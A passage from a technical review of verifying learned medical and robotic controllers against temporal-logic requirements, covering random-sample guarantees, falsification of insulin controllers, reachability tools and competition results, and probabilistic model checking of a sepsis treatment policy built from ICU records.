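These limits apply to a single controller. The inflammation controller's 99% pass rate is an average over eight trained circuits, and a patient would receive only one. If one circuit accounted for all the failures, it would fail on about 8% of its test patients, and a circuit picked at random would have a one-in-eight chance of being that one.

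The test score of the best-scoring circuit tends to overstate how well it performs, because luck helps decide which circuit scores best. Suppose one of eight circuits passes all 400 randomly chosen tests. Any of the eight could have done so by luck, so a cautious calculation divides the allowed 5% chance of error by eight. This raises the upper limit on the circuit's failure rate from 0.75% to about 1.26%. Testing the chosen circuit again on new patients removes the need for this correction.

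A 2023 method for robots includes this kind of final test. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues first test an existing controller with random disturbances added to its actions. They then train a policy that may depart from the controller's actions by no more than those disturbances did. Finally, they test the trained policy itself, because it behaves differently from the controller they tested. It might, for example, choose the largest permitted departure every time, which random disturbances would almost never do.

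### Gaps in a grid

The limits in the table don't apply to the inflammation sweep, because its test patients form a grid. The limits assume that each test has an independent chance of landing on a failure. A grid's points are fixed, so every repeat of the sweep would hit or miss the same failing regions.

A failing region 0.1 wide in p (the bacteria-killing rate) and 20 wide in starting load would fit between the training values, which are 0.158 and 26.3 apart. It would fill 0.13% of the range, so 400 random tests would miss it about 59% of the time. A 95% chance of hitting it would require about 2,250 random tests.

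A grid can miss much larger regions than this. The test values of p lie just above training values, which leaves gaps about 0.13 wide that contain neither. If every patient in one of these gaps failed, whatever the starting load, about 4.3% of the range would fail, but the policy would still pass at every point on both grids. The chance that 400 random tests would all miss such a gap is about one in 50 million.

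Failures should collect where p is low and the load is high, a corner the training grid includes, so a narrow failing strip in the middle of the range seems unlikely. This is less certain because the controller suppresses inflammation less when it detects more bacteria. A small infection might give too weak a signal to stop the suppression, and could then last longer than a large one.

The sweep also has an obvious gap at small infections. The two lowest training loads are 0 and 26.3, and the lowest test load is 25, so no patient in either set starts with a load between 0 and 25. A load of 5 is already fifty times the threshold. Larger infections pass through these levels as they clear, but by then inflammation has had time to rise. A few dozen extra simulations would show whether small infections are a problem.

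A grid of twenty values for each of ten parameters would have about 10^13 combinations, and simulating them all at a thousand per second would take more than 300 years.

### Covering the gaps with a bound on change

A grid can support a conclusion about every patient in the range if one knows how fast robustness can change between neighbouring patients. Suppose robustness changes by at most Lp for each unit of p and at most LB for each unit of starting load. No patient in the training range is more than half a step from a grid point, which is 0.079 in p and 13.2 in load. Every patient therefore passes if every grid patient's robustness is greater than

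0.079·Lp + 13.2·LB

Robustness here can't exceed 0.1, so this sum must be below 0.1. Even if p had no effect, LB would have to be less than 0.0076.

Patients who clear their infections meet this condition easily. If a load starts at 407 and halves every hour, it is about 0.012 after 15 hours, and one more unit at the start would add only 0.00003. But the bound also has to hold for any patient in the gaps whom the controller might fail. If an infection stayed at its starting level, one more unit at the start would lower the robustness by one unit. To allow for this, LB must be at least 1, which is more than 130 times too large for the grid. The load values would have to be less than 0.2 apart, which means at least 2,500 of them for each value of p.

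Estimating the bound on how fast robustness changes from differences between grid points would be circular, because robustness would change faster in a failing region between the points than those differences suggest. Dividing the margin by its threshold doesn't help either, since that scales the margin and its rate of change by the same factor.

A logarithmic margin does help. For the patient whose load halves every hour, log10(0.1/B) is about 0.9 at hour 15. As long as the load at hour 15 is proportional to the starting load, raising the start from 407 to 420 changes this margin by only 0.014, whether or not the infection is clearing. Someone would still have to prove a bound that includes the controller's reaction to the load. Tools that compute reachable sets are used to prove such bounds.

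### Searching for the worst patient

Falsification uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the standard formulation, which is to find the starting state and inputs that make robustness as low as possible. A simulation with negative robustness is a counterexample. An input that varies over time, such as sensor error, has infinitely many possible shapes, so researchers usually describe it by a finite list of numbers that an optimiser adjusts.

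Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2017) tested the unmodified code, about 900 lines, of a real system for overnight insulin control. The system forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, then decides whether to stop the pump, continue as normal or add insulin. Clinical trials of an earlier version had gone well, so the researchers searched for rare combinations of events that a trial might never encounter.

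A tool called S-TaLiRo searched for violations by varying 127 inputs to the simulation. About 120 were sensor errors, each between −20 and +20 mg/dL, and the rest included the timing and size of two meals and the patient's own insulin doses. For each of ten properties, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran the search up to seven times and stopped each run at the first violation.

| Behaviour the search looked for | Result |
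|---|---|
| Normal insulin resumes with glucose at or below 70, before the pump reaches its limit on time off | 5 cases |
| The controller adds extra insulin with glucose at or below 80 | None in 750 simulations |
| The controller adds extra insulin, then stops the pump within 30 minutes | About 4 cases |
| The pump is off for less than 70% of the time glucose is low | 5 cases |
| The pump stops with glucose at or above 300 | 5 cases |
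| Glucose is above 180 for more than 70% of the simulation | Found |
| Glucose is above 300 for more than 3 hours in total | Found |
| Glucose falls too low with the controller on, but stays above 80 with it off | 2 cases |
| Glucose exceeds 300 with the controller on, but stays below 180 with it off | None in about 700 simulations |
| Time in range with the controller on is under 70% of what it is with the controller off | 8 cases |

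One simulated night showed all three high-glucose behaviours. Glucose reached about 400 mg/dL because the patient had taken too little insulin for a meal, and sensor error then made the controller stop the pump for five minutes. Sensor error was the most important cause of the violations overall. It had distorted the forecast in the case where normal insulin resumed while glucose was low. The researchers suggested making the forecast less sensitive to noise, or requiring glucose to rise above a minimum before insulin resumes.

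Each counterexample proves that the simulated system can violate the requirement, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. The search could choose any sensor error within 20 mg/dL for every reading, and real sensors may not produce the sequences of errors it chose. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say they don't know how likely the violations are, and want likelihood scores before anyone changes the software in response. The patient model also leaves out the body's own defences against low glucose, so it may be less accurate when glucose is low.

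The two unsuccessful searches are harder to interpret. The tool used uniform random search, which had worked better than simulated annealing, a more elaborate optimiser. If its draws were independent, 750 simulations without a violation give a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.4% on the share of such draws that would violate the requirement.

But uniform draws almost never produce some realistic faults. A drifting sensor can read too high for an hour, and a controller that uses those readings may give too much insulin. If errors are independent and the sensor takes a reading every five minutes, the chance that all twelve readings in a given hour are at least 10 mg/dL too high is about one in 17 million. A low failure rate among these draws is therefore little evidence of how the controller would perform for patients whose sensors drift.

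An optimiser can find such sequences if robustness falls steadily as the search approaches them. In 2015, Cameron and colleagues ran three kinds of search on a different insulin controller, with nearly 130 inputs. One requirement, that glucose never stay at or above 240 mg/dL for 180 minutes, had the same form as the 15-hour infection limit. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples near the worst cases found so far, found a violation within three seconds. It also found a glucose peak of 472 mg/dL, above the limit of 350, in under five seconds.

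None of the three searches found 150 continuous minutes at or below 70 mg/dL, although they ran for almost an hour. The closest case had 150 minutes at or below 85, and it came from uniform random search rather than either of the optimisers. Cameron and colleagues say simulation-based methods typically have "very weak mathematical guarantees", and that no single optimiser is sure to find the lowest robustness.

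More recent tools can fail too. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports success on 33 of 37 benchmark problems. When a search fails on a new system, the failure alone does not show whether the system is safe or the search missed a violation.

The inflammation controller would be easy to search for failures, with only two quantities to vary, but its robustness would be a poor guide. Because of the 0.1 cap, robustness would be nearly flat over most of the range and would give little indication of which direction leads towards failure. Searching for the longest unbroken infection, measured in hours on closely spaced samples, would provide a slope to follow.

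### What a random sample guarantees

Random sampling can't show that no patient fails, but it does give a precise guarantee about how many do. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, draw N cases at random, compute the robustness of each, and record the lowest value, r. They then prove that

with confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at least a fraction 1 − ε of all cases have robustness of r or more.

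The guarantee holds because the lowest of N draws can lie above the worst fraction ε of cases only if every draw misses that fraction, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. If r is above zero, the guarantee is that at most a fraction ε of cases fail, and the result reduces to the limits in the first table. If r is negative, the guarantee still holds, but it only bounds how badly most cases can do.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

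- The draws are independent, and all come from the distribution that the conclusion is about.
- The controller and the formula don't change after the draws.
- The simulation computes each trace accurately enough to get its robustness right.

The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has or how abruptly robustness changes between neighbouring cases. Akella and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots that had to reach their goals without colliding. Covering 97.25% of cases with 99.9999% confidence takes 496 tests, and they ran 500. In 50 repetitions with three robots, the share of cases with robustness below the recorded minimum never exceeded 1.14%. The highest share with six robots, also using 500 tests, was 1.46%.

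The same experiment shows why a perfect pass rate doesn't prove safety. In one set of 500 tests with three robots, the lowest robustness was 0.0103, so every test passed. Across the 50 repetitions, the lowest value was −2.26, so the same controller failed at least one test in another set of 500. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly warns that every model in a random sample may meet a requirement that another model in the range violates.

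Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee about the next case. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain how to apply it to temporal logic. One chooses an acceptable failure probability δ, simulates K random patients and ranks them by robustness. For 400 patients and a δ of 1%, one takes the fourth-lowest robustness, and there is at least a 99% chance that the next random patient's robustness will be at least that high. The method can therefore tolerate three failures among the 400.

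This 99% is an average over all the sets of 400 patients one might have drawn. An unlucky set can give a bound that covers fewer than 99% of patients. With three failures in 400 tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.9%, almost twice δ. Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee than the 95% limit, but it needs fewer tests. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 patients, while the 95% limit needs about 30,000.

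Lindemann and colleagues also give versions that hold with a chosen confidence for the set actually drawn. The simplest relies on a general inequality and is much less efficient. With 400 patients and 95% confidence, it can't certify a failure rate below about 6%, even if every patient passes.

Random sampling would suit the inflammation controller well. Palanques-Tost and colleagues aim to satisfy the formula for the largest possible subset of starting conditions and parameter values, and a random test estimates the size of that subset. They would need to choose one circuit, keep it fixed and replace the grid with random draws. If 3,000 draws produced no failures, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the range fails the formula.

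### Which patients the guarantee covers

That 0.1% would describe patients drawn uniformly from the modeller's range, in which a starting load between 0 and 10 is as common as one between 490 and 500. Nothing suggests that real infections are distributed this way. Suppose the controller always fails when the starting load is above 495, and only then. It fails for 1% of uniformly drawn patients. But if people tend to reach hospital late, and a fifth of them have loads above 495, it fails for 20% of hospital patients.

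Hospital patients may differ from test patients, but if we assume that no kind of patient is more than k times as common in the hospital as in the test, the hospital failure rate is at most k times the test failure rate. For example, if k is 10 and the test failure rate is at most 0.75%, the hospital failure rate is at most 7.5%. This bound doesn't apply if the hospital treats patients outside the tested range, because no finite k covers patients who never appear in the test.

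Recent work on conformal prediction handles such differences in two ways. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate how much more or less common each kind of trace is in deployment than in training, and weight the traces accordingly. This requires some deployment data, which nobody has for a molecular circuit that exists only as equations. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes widening the safety margin enough to cover any population within a stated statistical distance of the tested one. This requires no deployment data, but whoever uses the method has to justify the distance.

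Even with the right mix of patients, a failure rate can hide a group for whom the treatment always fails. The inflammation model contains no randomness, so each virtual patient either always passes or always fails. A failure rate of 0.5% could mean that every patient with a slow killing rate and a heavy infection fails. If a clinician could measure both quantities, it would be wrong to tell such a patient that the treatment works 99.5% of the time. Lindemann and colleagues note that samples cannot give a guarantee for each particular input without further assumptions. The model's equations can supply those assumptions, and a proof about every patient in the range has to start from them.

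## Proving the requirement for every patient in a range

Reachability analysis uses a model's equations to follow every patient in a range at once. The reachable set is the set of all states the patients can be in at a given time. Programs can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute a somewhat larger region that encloses it and check the formula on that region.

### One step of the calculation

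Take an invented model in which the bacterial load B falls at a rate of k·B per hour. Each patient has a fixed k between 0.6 and 0.8, and the starting loads lie between 400 and 410. A simple program could cover the first 0.1 hours like this:

1. Guess a range that no patient's load will leave during the step, such as 360 to 410.
2. Work out how fast the load can change within that range. The slowest fall is 0.6 × 360 = 216 units per hour, and the fastest is 0.8 × 410 = 328.
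3. Check the guess. No load can fall by more than 32.8 units in 0.1 hours, so every load stays between 367.2 and 410. This lies inside the guessed range, which proves that the guess was right. If it didn't, the program would try a wider range or a shorter step.
4. Compute the range at the end of the step. Every load has fallen by between 21.6 and 32.8 units, so it now lies between 367.2 and 388.4. The next step starts from this range.

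The range confirmed in step 3 holds at every moment of the time step, so it includes what happens between two samples, which a simulation can miss.

With several variables, the range becomes a box with one dimension per variable. A parameter that differs between patients can be an extra variable that stays constant over time.

The enclosure is slightly too large, since the true loads after 0.1 hours lie between 369.2 and 386.1. The program got its lower limit by starting from a load of 400 and subtracting the fall for a load of 410, but no patient has both loads at once. These errors build up, so after about 1.8 hours the program's range would stretch from 0 to about 219, even with extremely short steps, while the true loads lie between 96 and 140. From then on its range would keep growing, although every patient's load is falling.

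Serious tools avoid much of this by tracking how the current state depends on the starting state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, JuliaReach, represents the state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small error range. JuliaReach then checks the error range much as the guess above was checked, and enlarges the range or shortens the step if the check fails.

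### Evaluating the formula on enclosures

An enclosure contains many patients, so a predicate such as "B ≤ 0.1" has three possible results. Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, define them as follows:

- True, if the whole enclosure satisfies the predicate.
- False, if no part of it does.
- Undetermined, if the enclosure lies across the threshold.

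The temporal operators combine these results over the window. "Eventually" is true if its condition is true at one or more moments, and false if the condition is false throughout. "Always" is true if its condition is true throughout, and false if the condition is false at one or more moments. In all other cases, the result is undetermined.

A result of "true" is a proof because every real trace of the model lies inside the enclosures. Making an enclosure larger can change the result from "true" to "undetermined", but it can never produce "true" when a patient in the range fails the requirement.

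A result can be "undetermined" even when every patient meets the requirement. In the invented model, even the slowest patient's load reaches 0.1 after 13.9 hours, within the 15-hour limit, but the simple program couldn't prove this because its range never shrinks below the threshold. Besset and colleagues list other causes, such as steps that are too long or a run that is too short for the formula. The result may also be undetermined because some patients pass and others fail.

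An "eventually" requirement can be undetermined even with perfect enclosures. Suppose one patient's load is below 0.1 only between hours 5 and 6, and another's only between hours 10 and 11. Both satisfy "eventually[0,15] (B ≤ 0.1)", but they are never below the threshold at the same time. Splitting the starting box so that the two patients fall into different pieces solves this.

A result of "false" means that every patient in the box fails the requirement, which is rare. To show that a controller sometimes fails, it's easier to find one patient who fails the requirement by simulation, then compute guaranteed bounds around that single trace to rule out numerical error. CORA, a widely used reachability tool, does this on most problems before it attempts a proof.

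Shorter steps and smaller boxes give tighter enclosures but take longer to compute. The 2025 method of Besset and colleagues saves time by recording which enclosures caused an undetermined result and recomputing only those. In one of their examples, this was seven times faster than refining without that information.

A proof that covers only some patients still gives a lower bound for the whole population. If it covers 85% of the population, at least 85% satisfies the formula. Besset and colleagues applied this to a car driven by a neural network, with random errors in its steering and throttle. They estimated from random simulations that the car had about a 98% chance of satisfying the formula, and used a proof for one set of errors to guarantee a chance of at least 85.3%. The guaranteed figure is lower partly because it treats every error outside that set as violating the formula.

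For systems with linear equations, *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how to convert an STL formula into a form that a program can evaluate directly on reachable sets. The inflammation controller isn't linear, because its two circuit species inactivate each other at a rate that depends on the product of their concentrations.

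### Training first and proving afterwards

In July 2026, Beaudin and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the inflammation controller, combined gradient training with this kind of proof. Their method searches for parameters that make a system satisfy an STL formula from every starting state in a box:

1. Draw 128 random sets of parameters and simulate each from tens or hundreds of thousands of starting states. Keep the 8 to 16 sets with the best worst-case robustness.
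2. In each round of training, simulate from new random starting states. Some of these lie on the surface of the box, where extreme traces often begin. Add 32 more from a buffer of up to 1,024 starting states that failed in earlier rounds.
3. Adjust the parameters to raise the average robustness of the worst 5% of cases, using the trainable margin described earlier.
4. Pick the parameters with the best worst-case robustness on a test set. Compute their reachable set in CORA and evaluate the formula on it.

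During training, a small neural network adds a correction to the system's equations, which makes the formula easier to satisfy at first. A penalty pushes the correction towards zero, and the proof uses the original equations.

| System | State variables | Trained parameters | Starting box | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with four rotors | 12 | 6 | Positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero, rotation rates within 0.02, angles exactly zero | 5 s |
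| Gene network | 6 | 18 | Four variables from 0 to 0.4, two from 0.9 to 1 | 25 s |
| Laub–Loomis model of enzyme activity | 7 | 14 | Every variable within 0.1 of its central value | 20 s |

Many training runs failed. With 200 extra rounds, training converged from all 8 starting points for the Laub–Loomis model but from only 1 of 12 for the gene network. Smoothing the robustness calculation didn't help in preliminary experiments and sometimes made matters worse. This is some evidence that the calculation's abrupt minimums and maximums didn't cause the inflammation controller's failed runs.

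Failed training runs matter less when the parameters are verified afterwards, because training needs to find only one good set and the proof doesn't depend on how it was found. Beaudin and colleagues verified the best parameters for all three systems. Training used one-second time steps, but the proofs also hold at every moment in between. In the Laub–Loomis model, the standard parameters let one quantity rise above 4.5, while the trained parameters provably keep it at or below that level.

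Each proof covers every starting state in the box, but only for one fixed set of parameters. The drone's trained parameters include its mass and the length of its arms, so the proof doesn't cover a slightly heavier drone. A similar proof for a treatment could fix the controller's weights, since the designer chooses them, but it would have to cover a range of values for anything that differs between patients, such as how fast their bodies kill bacteria.

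### How far the tools have got with neural networks

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests reachability tools on systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. A typical one has three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

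For seven of the 12 benchmarks, at least one tool proved the requirement from the full starting set. Two others have some versions that meet the requirement and some that violate it, and the tools found a violation in one more benchmark. The remaining two, docking a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart, are unsolved for their full starting sets. When an attempt fails, the report lists the result as "unknown" and doesn't count timeouts separately.

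| Benchmark | Starting set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance, 5 s | Lead car's position known to within a 20 m range, speeds to within 0.2 m/s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Turning a rigid body, 3 s | Six variables, each with a range of 0.01 | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it, in 3 to 7 s |
| Drone holding its height, 5 s | Six variables, each with a range of 0.8 | CORA took 33 s; CROWN-Reach took 58 min with 1,024 boxes; JuliaReach succeeded only with ranges a hundredth as wide |
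| Pole on a cart, 10 s | Four variables, with ranges of 0.1 or 0.2 | CORA succeeded only with ranges 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | Two positions with ranges of 36 m, two speeds with ranges of 0.56 m/s | No tool proved it; JuliaReach succeeded with the speed ranges halved |

Starting sets are often tiny, as in the second row, and the longest run is 40 seconds. Simulations of the docking controller looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew until it was useless. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this many interactions between the network and the system loosen the enclosures.

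How a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. One benchmark includes two controllers for the same robot, which has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The first controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The second was trained on small sets of states instead of single states, to make it more robust. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds, while JuliaReach could verify only the second.

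The results also depend on how the controller is connected to the system. In most of these benchmarks, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant until the next reading. immrax can't represent this, so it treats the network as acting continuously. Under that assumption, a pendulum controller violates the requirement that the other three tools had verified for it.

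None of the 12 benchmarks is medical, but reachability analysis has also been used for insulin control. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) studies a controller that switches between preset insulin rates as blood glucose moves from one range to another. It pairs the controller with the Dalla Man model, a detailed set of equations for glucose and insulin, and checks whether glucose stays in a safe range over a 720-minute night. The study shows that the method can be applied to a realistic patient model over many hours. Because engineers wrote the controller's rules by hand, it doesn't show that the method can handle a learned insulin policy.

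### What a proof for the inflammation controller would take

Nobody appears to have published a proof for the inflammation controller, and the same group's 2026 paper verifies other systems. The controller's single perceptron is far smaller than any network in the competition, so network size is not the main difficulty.

The proof would need seven state variables: the four quantities in the patient model, the two circuit species Z1 and Z2, and the bacteria-killing rate p, which stays constant. Treating a constant like p as a state variable is standard practice. One benchmark in the competition's nonlinear category has two linked oscillators and a constant that can take any value from 1 to 3. Geretti and colleagues report that JuliaReach verified it in 0.4 seconds, while CORA had to split the starting set into 13 pieces and took almost ten minutes. Another tool, Ariadne, couldn't finish in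 a reasonable time.

The circuit's speed is a bigger problem. Z1 and Z2 inactivate each other with a rate constant of 1,000, so when z1 is 10, Z2 disappears at a rate of 10,000 per time unit, whereas the infection takes hours. Equations that mix such different speeds are called stiff, and they usually force a program to take very short steps. A stiff chemical reaction in the competition also has a rate constant of 1,000, and the four enclosure-based tools needed between 10,000 and 33,430 steps to cover 40 time units of it from a single starting point. At the same rate, the 800 time units of the inflammation simulation would take 200,000 to 670,000 steps for every box.

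Combining variables so that the fast terms cancel might remove the problem. In the same chemical benchmark, the task was to bound the sum of three concentrations. The fast terms cancel in that sum, so the theorem prover KeYmaera X could show in 0.2 seconds that the sum never changes. As shown earlier, the circuit's fast terms also cancel in the difference d = z1 − z2, leaving only production and slow decay: dd/dt = v1 − v2 − β·d.

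The output z1 equals d plus m when d is positive and m otherwise, where m is the smaller of the two concentrations. Production adds to m at a rate of at most v, the larger production rate, and inactivation removes at least γ·m². So if the circuit starts empty, m never exceeds √(v/γ), where v is at its largest value during the run. With a weight of 0.1 and a bacterial load of 500, v is about 50 and the limit on m is about 0.22.

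A program could then track d instead of z1 and z2, and treat m as an unknown disturbance between 0 and 0.22. The real m is always one of the permitted disturbances, so a proof for this simpler system also covers the original circuit. But the simpler system allows the circuit to leak up to 0.22 units of output during an infection, when it should be almost off. If that leak prevented a proof, the program could use a tighter limit. With v1 at 50 and d held at −10, for example, the leak would settle below 0.005.

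Until the infection arrives at time 200, p has no effect and every patient follows the same trace. A program could enclose that trace and then set the load to the range 0 to 500 and p to the range 12 to 15. These ranges would include the small infections that both the training and test grids miss.

Those ranges are far too wide for one box. In Geretti and colleagues' tests on the standard Laub–Loomis model, making the starting box ten times wider in every direction raised CORA's time from 9 to 248 seconds. Another tool, DynIbex, went from 12 seconds to 30 minutes, even with the box split, but JuliaReach took about a second in both cases. For the inflammation controller, dividing the ranges into boxes 5 units wide in load and 0.1 wide in p would give 3,000 boxes. At a minute each, they would take about two days on one processor, and many could run in parallel. Boxes of that size might still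 be too wide, and someone would have to try them to find out.

For each box, a proof of the infection limit must show that the whole enclosure is at or below 0.1 at some moment no later than time 215, assuming time is in hours, and that it never stays above 0.1 for longer than 15 hours after that moment. The second part is easiest to prove by showing that the enclosure never rises above 0.1 again. The proof for tissue damage should use the repaired clause.

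The infection limit must also hold indefinitely, while reachability tools normally stop at a fixed time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, note that closed-loop proofs for neural networks often cover only seconds. They start from a set of permitted actions that someone has already proved safe for unlimited time, then check that the network always chooses one of them. They proved unlimited-time safety this way for some aircraft collision-avoidance scenarios. No one has worked out such a set for the inflammation model.

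There may be an easier way to cover unlimited time here. Suppose the enclosure at time 800 fits inside the enclosure at time 790. The equations don't change with time, so the enclosures from 790 to 800 also contain every state the system can reach in the next ten hours, and in every ten hours after that. If the formula's limits hold throughout the interval from 790 to 800, they hold at all later times, provided no new infection arrives.

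A proof is possible only if the controller satisfies the formula for every patient, so the sensible first step is to choose one circuit and search for counterexamples. A circuit with no failures might still satisfy the formula by too small a margin to prove, because the margin must exceed the looseness of the enclosures. Retraining with a loss that rewards a margin would probably be quicker than trying to prove the requirement for a circuit that barely meets it.

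## Proving properties of a policy on a model built from hospital records

Reachability tools compute a region that contains every state a continuous model can reach, which is difficult when one region has to cover many patients. If a model instead has a finite list of states and a known probability for every move between them, probabilistic model checking can calculate how likely an outcome is without simulating patients. Gross applied this method to a sepsis model built from hospital records and to a policy trained on that model.

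### Decision processes, chains and queries

When the probabilities also depend on a choice of action, the model is a Markov decision process. It has the Markov property, so only the current state and action matter. Gross's toy sepsis model, mentioned earlier, has four states:

| Current state | Treatment | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | A | Intermediate (0.7) or survived (0.3) |
| Admitted | B | Intermediate (0.4) or died (0.6) |
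| Intermediate | A | Survived (0.8) or died (0.2) |

A policy picks one treatment for each state, which leaves one row of transition probabilities per state and turns the model into a Markov chain. Two policies are possible here, so there are two chains.

In the notation of PRISM, a widely used model checker, the query for the probability of eventual survival is

P=? [ F "survived" ]

where F means "eventually". The program works backwards from the final states to admission, which gives the values found earlier: 0.86 under treatment A and 0.32 under treatment B.

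The queries Pmax=? and Pmin=? can be run without supplying a policy. At each state, the program chooses the action with the highest value for Pmax or the lowest for Pmin. At admission, these are treatment A and treatment B, respectively. In larger models, patients can return to earlier states, so the program repeats the backward calculation until the values converge.

The "until" operator, U, restricts which states a patient can pass through before reaching a target state. The query P=? [ !"intermediate" U "survived" ] returns the probability of surviving without passing through the intermediate state, which is 0.3 under treatment A and zero under treatment B.

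### From patient records to probabilities

Gross's full analysis uses a benchmark by Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*. They built it from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012:

1. Divide each stay into four-hour blocks, and describe the patient in each block with 47 numbers, such as vital signs, laboratory results and recent doses.
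2. Group similar blocks into clusters. Each cluster is a state. With three extra states for how a stay ends, the model has 716.
3. Sort treatments into five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which makes 25 actions.
4. For each state and action, count how often patients moved to each next state, and divide by the number of times clinicians chose that action.

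Gross added a starting state that sends patients to the others in the proportions seen at admission, for a total of 717.

Step 4 is unreliable for rare treatments, so Choudhary and colleagues kept only actions that clinicians had used more than 20 times in a given state. If a policy picks any other action, the model substitutes a random choice among the common ones. The model therefore can't simulate unusual or reckless treatment. A policy that picks actions at random has a survival rate of 78% in the model, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy.

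Lowering the cut-off from 20 uses to 5 raises the best policy's survival rate from 88% to 96%, although only 77% of the patients in the records survived. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that policies relied on rare treatments that had happened to turn out well.

A higher cut-off reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose five treatments each save 80% of patients, and the records contain 21 uses of each. The highest of the five recorded survival rates will be about 90% on average, purely by chance. Many of the model's probabilities rest on even less data. The records contain roughly 226,000 four-hour steps and Gross's version of the model has 112,821 transitions, so each transition has only about two recorded steps on average.

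### Bounds on every policy

Gross used COOL-MC, a tool that runs the model checker Storm and labels states by their clinical values. "Severe organ failure" means a score in the top quarter on SOFA, a standard scale of organ dysfunction. "High lactate" also means a value in the top quarter, and "low blood pressure" means a value in the bottom quarter. The table gives the lowest and highest probability of each outcome over all policies.

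| Outcome | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having severe organ failure | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ failure at some point | 0.4428 | not reported |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.5274 | not reported |
| Severe organ failure and high lactate together | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Severe organ failure and low blood pressure together | 0.1865 | not reported |
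| Death without ever having severe organ failure | 0.0504 | not reported |
| Death without ever having low blood pressure | 0.0532 | not reported |

The gap between 0.633 and 0.8751 shows that treatment affects survival in this model. A new policy's survival rate is easier to interpret alongside these bounds. The lower bound is the worst result among treatments that clinicians commonly gave, so bad care outside that set could lead to even lower survival.

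Gross calls several of these harms unavoidable because no policy brings the probability of low blood pressure below 52.74%. However, the query also counts patients admitted with low blood pressure, which no treatment could have prevented. Subtracting the share of these patients would show how much low blood pressure develops after admission under every policy.

The last two rows are easy to misread. A policy could reduce deaths without organ failure by letting patients develop organ failure before they die, so a lower figure isn't necessarily better. Each bound may also need a different policy, so one policy may not be able to achieve all the best values.

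### A trained policy that matches the optimum

Gross then trained a neural network to choose treatments from the 47 clinical values:

1. Storm computed an optimal policy for survival.
2. The network learned to copy that policy's choices, in 65 passes through the data.
3. The network trained for another 25,000 simulated stays with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A shield checked every action against the list of optimal ones and replaced any other action with a random choice from the list.

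The trained policy's survival probability is 0.8751, equal to the best possible value to four decimal places. This is unsurprising because the network started as a copy of an optimal policy and could then carry out only optimal actions. It also has more than 800,000 weights and needs to store only about 700 choices. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, PPO without this starting policy or restriction on actions reached an average of 0.86 after about 387,000 simulated stays.

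Gross describes the shield as part of training. If it was off during the final check, the result shows that the network had learned to make the optimal choices without it. The result is not evidence that the network would choose well for a patient whose values differ from the cluster averages it was trained on.

COOL-MC builds only the chain that the policy produces, starting from the initial state and adding the states the policy can reach. Here the policy could reach all 717 states, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. The method is more useful when a model is too large to analyse in full.

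In the chain, the policy gives neither fluids nor vasopressors in 32.4% of states, and 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving either. About 54% of patients receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at some point, and about 10% receive the maximum dose of both.

### The input behind the decisions

Gross tested which clinical values the policy relies on, since the survival figure doesn't show this. In the first test, Gross disconnected one input at a time from the network and recalculated the survival probability, which dropped most without the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. In the second, Gross shuffled one input's values between states and counted how often the policy changed its choice. The previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states.

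Gross suspects that the policy has learned to continue or adjust the last dose, with little regard to the patient's condition. This works in the model because each state has one fixed set of 47 values, so the previous dose is a good clue to how the patient is doing. It could mislead in a hospital that gives fluids more freely, where a high previous dose might reflect local habits more than how ill the patient is.

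In the model, the policy's input includes the average previous dose for the cluster, which may differ from the dose the policy has just given. At a bedside, the input would include the policy's own last dose, so if it tends to follow high doses with more high doses, an early mistake could persist.

Neither test shows whether the policy's recommendation rises and falls with the previous dose. To check, one could vary the previous dose while keeping the patient's other 46 values fixed, and see how the recommendation changes.

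### Adding a limit on duration

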